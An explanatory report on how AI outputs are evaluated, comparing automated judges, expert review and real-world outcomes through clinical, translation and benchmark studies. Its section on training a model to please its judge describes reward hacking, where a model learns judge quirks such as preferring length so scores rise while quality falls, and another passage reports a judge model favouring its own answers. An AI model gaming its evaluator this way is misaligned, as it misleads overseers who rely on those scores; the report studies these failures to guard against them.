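# Evaluating AI outputs with expert review, automated judges and real-world outcomes

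## Automated judges, expert review and real outcomes: the basic ideas

AI evaluation means finding out how good an AI system's outputs are, for example whether a translation is accurate, a piece of software runs, or a suggested treatment is sound. Evaluators can have another program score the output, ask an expert to review it, or follow the output into use and record what happens. These three sources of evidence differ greatly in price and can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

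Researchers have tried all three methods on AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's electronic notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a red alert that helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic prescription.

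There are three ways to evaluate that alert. A second language model could compare the notes and the alert with Kenyan treatment guidelines and return a score within seconds. A physician could read the same record and decide whether the patient needed the antibiotic. To learn what happened to the patient, who went home without the antibiotic, someone has to telephone a week later and ask.

### The basic terms

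An automated judge is a program that scores AI outputs or picks the better of two. Some automated judges run fixed tests, such as checking whether a maths answer matches the known one or whether code gives the right results on a set of trial inputs. A fixed test returns the same verdict every time, and anyone can inspect its rule. However, it covers only what its writer thought to test, and nobody can write one for most free text. Other automated judges, usually language models, rate outputs by following written instructions, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. They can handle something like the antibiotic alert, but their verdicts are less predictable. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent twelve weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). The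 team's technical lead complained that adding something to the judge's instructions could change its scores.

Expert review means that a person qualified in the work an output concerns assesses that output. An expert label is the verdict or score the expert gives to one output.

An outcome is what happens after someone uses the output, such as a patient's recovery or the time a task takes. In one case reported by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One case can't show how often the tool helps, or how often it leads clinicians to refer healthy infants to specialists.

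A proxy is a quantity that evaluators measure in place of the one that matters, because it is cheaper or quicker to get. One proxy can stand in for another. A language model's rating of a clinician's notes is a proxy for a physician's rating of them, which is itself a proxy for whether the patient got well. Even a telephone call after a week is a proxy for the patient's health a year later.

### What the three sources found about one tool

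In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, while their colleagues worked without it. Korom and colleagues, most of them staff of Penda or OpenAI, then compared the two groups. (OpenAI also paid for the study.)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as an automated judge, rated the clinicians' notes, and its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Their ratings showed a smaller reduction of 12.7%, which is still about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

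The benefit was large according to the program and smaller according to the experts, but the study could not detect one in the patients' answers. To interpret a pattern like this, one has to know how each source tends to be wrong.

### Bias and sampling error

Sampling error comes from examining only some cases, and it shrinks as evaluators examine more. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

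Suppose an AI system gives advice in a very large number of visits, and 80% of the advice is sound. An automated judge passes 95% of the sound advice but also half of the unsound advice. On average, it passes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86% of all the advice. This is 6 percentage points above the true share of sound advice, and that difference is the judge's bias. Suppose also that experts always label the advice correctly but have time for only a few cases.

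The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, the typical distance between the result from a sample and the result from checking every case. For a proportion *p* and a random sample of *n* cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The typical total error from bias and sampling is √(bias² + standard error²).

| Who checks | Outputs checked | Average result | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
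|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 100 | 86% | 6 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Automated judge | 10,000 | 86% | 6 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Experts | 25 | 80% | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Experts | 100 | 80% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 400 | 80% | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Here, a hundred expert labels give a better estimate than ten thousand automated scores, and a million automated scores would do no better than ten thousand. Extra scores narrow the confidence interval without correcting the judge's bias. With 10,000 scores, the usual 95% interval runs from about 85.3% to 86.7% and excludes the true value. With fewer than about 45 expert labels, however, the experts' sampling error exceeds the judge's bias, and the automated judge gives the better estimate.

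Bias does less harm in a comparison of two systems. If a second system gives sound advice only 70% of the time, the same judge will pass 81.5% of its outputs. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.5, but the better system still scores higher. The comparison depends on the judge making the same mistakes at the same rate for both systems, which is often not the case.

It may well have failed in Nairobi. The 95% interval was 19.4% to 23.7% for GPT-4.1's figure and 6.8% to 18.3% for the physicians'. These don't overlap, so chance in the choice of visits is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as an explanation: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. AI Consult is a language model that assesses notes, and clinicians who work with it all day may learn to write notes that a language model rates highly, whether or not the care has improved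 as much.

The true figure may not be 12.7%, though. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than chance, and random labeling mistakes tend to make a real difference between two groups look smaller. The gap could come partly from the judge's bias and partly from noise in the physicians' ratings, and the study cannot separate the two.

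### Cost, delay, coverage and error

Canvas Medical, which sells medical records software, has published unusually detailed costs from tests of its own AI note-writing tool. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours reviewing cases and writing rubrics. Each clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost about $29.50, which implies a rate of about $100 an hour. A language model wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each.

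The company paid for the expensive kind so that it could reuse it. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), describes how a program applied the rubrics to seven versions of the tool and scored more than 216,000 pairs of note and rubric. The scoring cost about $10,000, or under five cents a pair. Clinicians would have needed about 4,750 hours to read the roughly 57,000 notes once, at five minutes each.

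Expert review takes a lot of effort as well as money. In the university team that Szymanski and colleagues observed, the teaching experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating. The task soon proved too tedious, and the developers took over the rating. This saved time, but much of the human evaluation no longer came from experts.

Outcomes take even longer to measure, and the most important ones are rare. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult run in 2025. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, there were 31 hospital admissions and deaths. Later simulations indicated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025,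 and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, OpenAI had released several stronger models than the one tested.

| | Automated judge | Expert review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cents per output | Tens of dollars for a careful clinical review | From one telephone call to a trial with thousands of patients |
| Delay | Seconds to hours | Days to months | Days to years, depending on the outcome |
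| Coverage | Every output | A sample | Only outputs that somebody used, and only people whom researchers can reach |
| Typical error | Bias, repeated across every score | Sampling error, and disagreement between reviewers | Sampling error when events are rare, missing follow-up, and other causes of the same result |

Outcomes can also make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care outside Penda when a physician judged that the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines, against 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. They attribute this to patients judging a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An evaluator who counted visits to other clinics as failures would have marked down the clinician who heeded the antibiotic alert. Follow-up calls also miss many patients, and Penda's reached only about 39%.

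Evaluators therefore need to combine these sources. Measuring an automated judge's bias takes labels from another source. Experts can supply those labels but cannot read everything. Outcomes come closest to what people care about, but a disappointing outcome doesn't show what went wrong. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, treatment failure was about equally common with and without the tool. An expert panel read 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate, but found that clinicians had fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of cases. The panel's labels suggest working on how clinicians use the advice, whereas the outcome alone might have suggested improving the advice itself.

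### From translation scores to language models as judges

Machine translation met this problem early. Developers changed their systems daily, while human evaluation took weeks or months. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed what they called an "automated understudy" to skilled human judges. BLEU counts how many of the words and short phrases in a machine translation also occur in translations by people. It caps the credit for repetition, so that the output "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 on single words if no reference translation contains "the" more than twice. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ as the shares of matching sequences of one to four words,

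BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the references.

The team then compared BLEU scores with human ratings, a practice that later work followed. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese, none of them professional translators, rated translations from three machine systems and two humans on a five-point scale. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the English speakers did. According to a footnote in the paper, BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over many sentences, a limit that still matters. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but the team expected such losses to cancel out when it compared systems.

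They don't always cancel out. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) recounts how Callison-Burch and colleagues explained in 2006 why human rankings of systems could differ from BLEU's. The mismatch can be very large on unusual material. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested chatbots on translating the ancient Greek physician Galen. Human evaluators gave one passage 97.9, but its BLEU score was 13.8%.

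Researchers responded by training metrics directly on human ratings. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025) dates this step to COMET and BLEURT in 2020, and the next step, using language models as judges, to 2023. The paper behind the second step was *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people pick the better of two answers. They also tried having GPT-4 grade one answer at a time and giving it a reference solution to grade against.

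GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. These figures did much to make automated judges respectable, but they leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%. The "experts" were mostly graduate students, and their judgments were preferences rather than findings of fact. Zheng and colleagues also documented several faults in the automated judges, including a bias toward longer answers.

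Translation researchers still rely on human judgment for the final result. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave an automatic ranking of the systems in the field's annual competition, but warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use automatic scoring to choose among them. The official human ranking was to replace it. Automatic methods also still perform differently on averages and single cases. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reported that large language models performed strongly at evaluating whole systems, while older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual segments.

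### Three ways to pair judges with people

Hybrid evaluation is any design in which automated judges and expert reviewers both contribute to the result. These designs differ mainly in how they use the experts' time.

One use of expert labels is to correct the judge's average score. The judge scores every output, and experts label a small random sample of them. We then adjust the judge's overall average by the average gap between the two on that sample, leaving individual scores unchanged. In the worked example, the judge's overall average is 86%, its scores on the sample are 6 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 80%.

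In escalation, the judge sends individual doubtful outputs to a human reviewer. If the judge in the example escalated every output it failed, reviewers would see 14% of the outputs, and about 71% of those would be unsound, compared with about 20% if they read outputs at random. But half of the unsound advice, a tenth of all outputs, would go out without human review.

Reviewers can also use the judge as an aid, reading its verdict or reasons before they decide. In an early version of this, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own choice. People called the judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of them had presumably noticed a mistake, and others may have deferred to a confident explanation. Either way, once an expert has read the judge's verdict, their label is no longer an independent check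 on the judge.

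## How an automated judge is built from expert criteria, and where it errs

Hybrid evaluation needs less expert time when the automated judge agrees with the experts on most outputs. To build a judge, developers can find out what experts look for, write it down as a rubric, and test whether a model that follows the rubric reaches the experts' verdicts. This is more careful than just asking a language model whether an answer is good, as many developers do.

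### From expert opinions to a working judge

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe an elaborate version of this process, which they used to build judges of AI answers about the news. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges.

The work starts with interviews in which senior experts read actual AI answers and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their opinion. A small team turns the transcripts into written standards. A largely separate group of experts then uses the standards to label a set of answers, without seeing each other's labels, and a senior expert settles each disagreement. If one standard keeps causing disputes, the team suspects the wording and rewrites it. Some disputes remain because reasonable experts differ, and those go to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree.

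The criterion "neutral" is too vague to score, so the experts replaced it with a flowchart that first sorts the user's request by type. If a user asks for the case for one side, making that case counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it.

Developers then put the rubric into the judge's instructions, often with a few labelled examples. They compare the judge's verdicts with the expert labels, read its explanations where the two differ, and adjust the instructions. Developers with thousands of labels can also train a model on them. Goldfarb and colleagues keep the standards fixed at this stage, so that tuning changes the judge and not the meaning of the labels. Finally, developers test the judge on expert labels they did not use for tuning, because the instructions can fit the quirks of the cases used to write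 them.

Chrome for Developers' guide *Build an expert judge* describes a version that takes much less work. Ideally, three experts mark 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail and give their reasons, and the majority verdict becomes the reference. The final test uses only 15 to 20 new outputs. With so few, a judge that matches the experts on 17 of 20 could, at 95% confidence, have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. To save time, the guide also suggests having a language model write the first labels for experts to correct, but the labels are then not independent of the model.

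Chrome for Developers advises repeating the check whenever the underlying model changes. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, shows that changing the judge can change the results. GPT-5.1 marked fewer rubric items as passed than the benchmark's own judge did for each of the 11 systems, and some systems changed places in the ranking.

### Criteria drift

Writing a rubric before grading any outputs is hard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and keeps the automated checks that best match those marks. In a study of nine industry practitioners using the tool, people needed criteria in order to grade, but they worked out what their criteria were by grading. Even those who had graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria, and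 some went back to change earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen. For instance, a doctor reviewing AI-written discharge letters might not think to forbid invented follow-up appointments until one appears in a letter.

A study of nine people can establish that criteria drift happens, but not how much it typically changes a system's score. Because drift happens, a rubric written before any grading is a first draft, and experts should regrade the earliest outputs under the final version. They should finish revising before the held-out test, or the test will measure agreement with criteria that are still changing. A new AI system may also make mistakes that no rubric item covers. Recomputing the judge's agreement on old outputs would not reveal them, so somebody has to read some of the new system's outputs.

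### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is probably the best-known set of expert rubrics. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth positive or negative points, for 5,000 health conversations. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available. Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for recommending an unproven remedy. An answer that advises emergency care but also recommends the remedy earns 2 points out of 15, or 13%.

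GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion. To check its verdicts, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs and measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Coin-flipping would score 0.5 at best. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, the physicians score only 0.672 when compared with one another.

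So the grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which isn't very well. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items. The overall scores implied by their verdicts on the same answer differed by an average of about 24 points out of 100.

The check also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, including 35,028 of the 41,180 in the part of the benchmark that *Does the Citation Matter?* used to grade Google's AI Overviews. The physicians' verdicts don't show whether GPT-4.1 is better or worse at applying these single-conversation criteria.

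Scores from different graders are not interchangeable. *MeditronFO* regraded an OpenAI model with a different grader and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores. The new grader's scores were 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but higher on the full benchmark, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other.

The latest version is HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, which covers clinicians' own tasks such as consultations, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for answers written by physicians. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI built the benchmark it used to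 rank its own models. Physicians keep supplying material for new rubrics, and have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for mental health conversations, added in September and developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

### What expert standards add

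Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether the interviews were worth the effort. One of their judges rates the sources an AI answer cites. It assigns each source to one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, flags state-controlled outlets, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 using a formula the experts devised. For comparison, the team asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges from a short description of the task and some sample answers.

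The table compares each judge with the experts. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

| Agreement with experts | Judge with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
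| Ranking whole answers (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The gain is large, but the comparison favoured the team's judge. The team tuned it repeatedly on about 230 labelled sources, while the coding agents saw no expert labels and had one round of revision. The agents also had to guess what counted as a bad source, which the expert standards defined. The results are good evidence that a judge needs to be told the experts' definitions, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the interviews and how much from the labels.

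Even the expert-guided judge reached only 0.37 when ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources. One likely reason is that an answer's score is the mean over its citations, which pulls most answers toward the middle, where small errors can change their order. Noise in the expert labels would also lower the figure. Someone could reasonably use this judge to flag doubtful sources, but should be wary of using it to decide which of two answers has better sources.

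### Scores, comparisons and yes/no items

The source judge gives verdicts on small, separate questions, and a formula combines them. Other judges give an output a single overall score or choose the better of two outputs. A single score works when there is nothing to compare the output with, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 is hard to define. Choosing between two outputs avoids that problem, but a bad output can still win if the other is worse. Yes/no questions show where an output failed, if someone thought of the right questions beforehand.

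*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a very large comparison of AI judges with experts, found serious problems with single scores. The team extracted the research problem from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They then invited the scientists who wrote each preprint to rate five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three AI systems also judged hypotheses using the same rubric and scale.

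No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of these questions. The main fault was that the judges put almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ones harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. When Bao and colleagues used the judges' scores to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel, the predictions were about as accurate as chance, partly because so many of the scores nearly tied.

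Asking the judges to directly compare the two hypotheses raised their accuracy to between 53% and 61%. But rewording the question in a logically equivalent way changed their choices.

Training on expert labels worked better. Bao and colleagues took a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, and trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The method, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each hypothesis a score *s* and treats the probability that the scientist prefers A to B as

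P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model until its scores make the scientists' choices as likely as possible. The trained model beat leading judge models by up to 27%, and it agreed with the scientists more than reviewers agreed with one another. This suggests that scientific taste is at least partly learnable, but that a rubric in the instructions did not convey it.

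### Order, length and family preference

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In a blinded review, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs without any tuning on expert labels.

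The models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the other systems differently. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It takes the number of pairs they put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs, which is six for four systems. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. GPT-5.5's score means it put about 2.4 of the six pairs in the physicians' order. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on every quality, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

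The exact figures are fragile because, with so few systems, swapping one pair changes tau by a third on any one quality. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed. This casts more doubt on the finding that its tool is best than on the finding that the judges and physicians disagreed. Pooling judges' verdicts cancels out their mistakes only to the extent that they make different ones, and here it did not resolve the disagreement with the physicians (the combined tau was −0.07).

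Judges may also favour machine-written text in general. In Bao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the human authors' hypotheses 4.36, and DeepSeek R1 also tended to favour the AI-generated ones. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the model under test. *JHealthBench-L* adds a second grader's ranking whenever the first grader and the model come from the same developer.

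Length is a harder case because human experts also respond to it. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system did well with the physicians on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs, which may account for part of its low ranking. Longer answers often contain more of what a physician needs, so some preference for length is justified. But rubrics can add to the effect. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied describe content that an answer should include, and a long answer has more chances to include it. HealthBench Professional now adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

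Order bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears, is the easiest of these faults to control. Feng and colleagues put the answers in random order, which stops the bias from favouring one system overall but leaves some individual verdicts wrong. An evaluator who needs reliable individual verdicts can run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the choice changes.

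The judges also erred in comparisons, where they gave larger margins between systems than the physicians did. Bao and colleagues saw the opposite in single scores, which were bunched together. An evaluator who applied a correction for bunched scores to comparisons would therefore exaggerate the margins further.

### Errors from missing information

Some mistakes occur mainly because the judge lacks information, rather than because of its preferences. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this cautious, fluent reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge pointed out that the first one included a range of prices.

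Across three judges, balanced accuracy (on which guessing scores 50%) was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for a missing source. Providing only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors.

A correct reference answer can make an automated judge less precise. On news summaries, giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding a good reference summary removed most of that gain. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, and the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

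### Training a model to please its judge

Developers also use judges to improve AI systems. The model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. But an answer can score well either because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean. On average, half of this lead is real quality and half is the judge's error, so the chosen answer is likely to be better than a typical one but not nearly as good as its score suggests.

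Training can do more damage than this, because a judge's errors follow patterns. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, the model can easily learn to write longer ones. The score may then keep rising after quality has stopped improving, or even while quality falls. This is another example of Goodhart's law, as the clinicians' notes in Nairobi may have been, but training optimizes for the score far more thoroughly.

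Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured a milder version, in which the model revised its answers on the judge's advice but received no training. The model had to follow instructions with constraints that a program could check. Its first answers met 84% of the constraints. After revisions advised by a judge that had not seen the task, the share fell to 70%, and it kept falling with each round. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%, and giving it a correct list of the constraints it had missed raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm as one that saw neither. This failure is realistic because developers often keep such constraints in hidden instructions that the judge never receives.

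One precaution is to hide part of the evaluation from the developer. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but not their test questions, and aim to replace about a third of the questions between rounds. Having experts grade some answers from before and after training also helps. If the judge's scores have risen and the experts' scores have not, the model has probably learned how to score well with the judge without giving better answers.

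### Judging narrow, checkable criteria

Automated judges do much better when each question is narrow and the answer is visible in the text. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, turned broad concerns about AI's effects on people into 809 measures, each tied to an observable behaviour in a conversation. In 83.3% of the cases experts reviewed, the majority of them agreed with the judge. In the work by Goldfarb and colleagues, the judge did best on a similarly plain question, whether a source is state-controlled, with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1.

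*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit research organisation RAND, compares several ways of giving a judge its criteria. It uses four sets of outputs that experts had already scored: school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA online. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

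| Outputs | Experts' rubric in one prompt | Criteria scored separately | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt tuned on synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA-ordering records | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The simplest method, a single prompt containing the experts' own rubric, was best or close to best every time. The error was smallest on the DNA-ordering records, where the rubric measures how far the agent got with a definite task. The more elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. For example, with the tuned prompt, four models had exactly the same average error on the DNA-ordering records, 18.8%, which suggests they were giving nearly every record the same score.

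The judge also compared well with people without specialist training. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was about 3 percentage points lower than three administrative assistants' error. On the biology questions, it did not differ reliably from three research assistants with little biology training. These groups are tiny. Dev and colleagues also tested only models that are now old, so newer judges may well do better.

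Breaking a rubric into smaller pieces did not reliably help. For the essays and the harmful requests, a language model had split the experts' general descriptions into sub-criteria, and the results were no better for the essays and much worse for the harmful requests. For the biology questions, the experts had listed the required points themselves, and scoring those points one at a time cut the error of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1, however, did slightly better with the whole list at once.

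## How expert reviewers work, alone and with the automated verdict in view

Developers who test an automated judge against expert labels treat those labels as correct, or close to it. How much they can rely on the labels depends on how the experts worked, especially whether they saw the judge's verdict before giving their own.

### Independent review

In independent review, experts assess outputs without seeing the automated judge's verdict or one another's. Evaluators have to decide who counts as an expert. A licence or a long career shows that someone can do the work, but grading is a different skill, so it makes sense to have candidates grade some trial outputs. The expertise also has to fit the task. A heart surgeon may be no better than a family doctor at judging advice about a child's rash.

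Blinded review hides who or what produced the work. Reviewers who know that an answer came from an AI system may look harder for mistakes or assume that its arithmetic is right. To prevent this, evaluators remove names and file details and put all the outputs in the same format.

Before the main review, reviewers usually go through calibration rounds, in which they label the same few outputs separately and then compare results. A disagreement may mean that one reviewer missed a fact, that the rubric is ambiguous, or that two reviewers hold different standards. The team clarifies the rubric and tries again on new outputs. It should leave the practice labels out of the final results, because the reviewers have discussed them. Calibration makes reviewers more consistent, but it can also teach them all to make the same mistake.

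In double rating, two reviewers label each output, and in adjudication, a third settles their disagreements. Suppose the verdict is pass or fail, each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two reviewers are both right on 64% of outputs, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on the remaining 32%. If the adjudicator is right on 80% of those, the final labels are right on 64% + 0.80 × 32% = 89.6% of outputs. This takes an average of 2.32 readings per output. Having all three reviewers read every output and taking the majority label would give the same accuracy but take three readings per output.

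The adjudicator never sees the 4% on which both reviewers were wrong. That share will be larger if the reviewers trained in the same place or misread the same line of the rubric. Evaluators should also keep the original labels, because adjudicated verdicts don't show how often the experts disagreed. Experts can disagree even about work their field has already accepted. Software maintainers, for example, re-approved only 68% of code already merged into their projects.

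### GDPval and its automated grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, applies blinded review to office work. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering design. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

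For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared AI systems' work with the professional's, both unlabeled, and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work, although experts could save some time by ranking several pieces of work together.

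The blinding was imperfect because the team removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who had used these systems could have guessed which one produced a file.

A comparison also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to review tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional. These experts most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. In about 29% of the ratings they judged it bad or worse, including roughly 3% where they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version to the professional's.

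Because this kind of review is so expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. To calculate this, the team scored each verdict as 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between verdicts *H* and *A* on one piece of work is

agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|,

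averaged over all the pieces. A tie and a win therefore count as half an agreement.

On average, the grader predicted an expert's choice almost as well as another expert's choice did. The five-point gap in agreement does not mean that the grader is only five points less accurate than an expert. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Above that baseline, the grader agreed with experts about three-quarters as much as experts agreed with each other.

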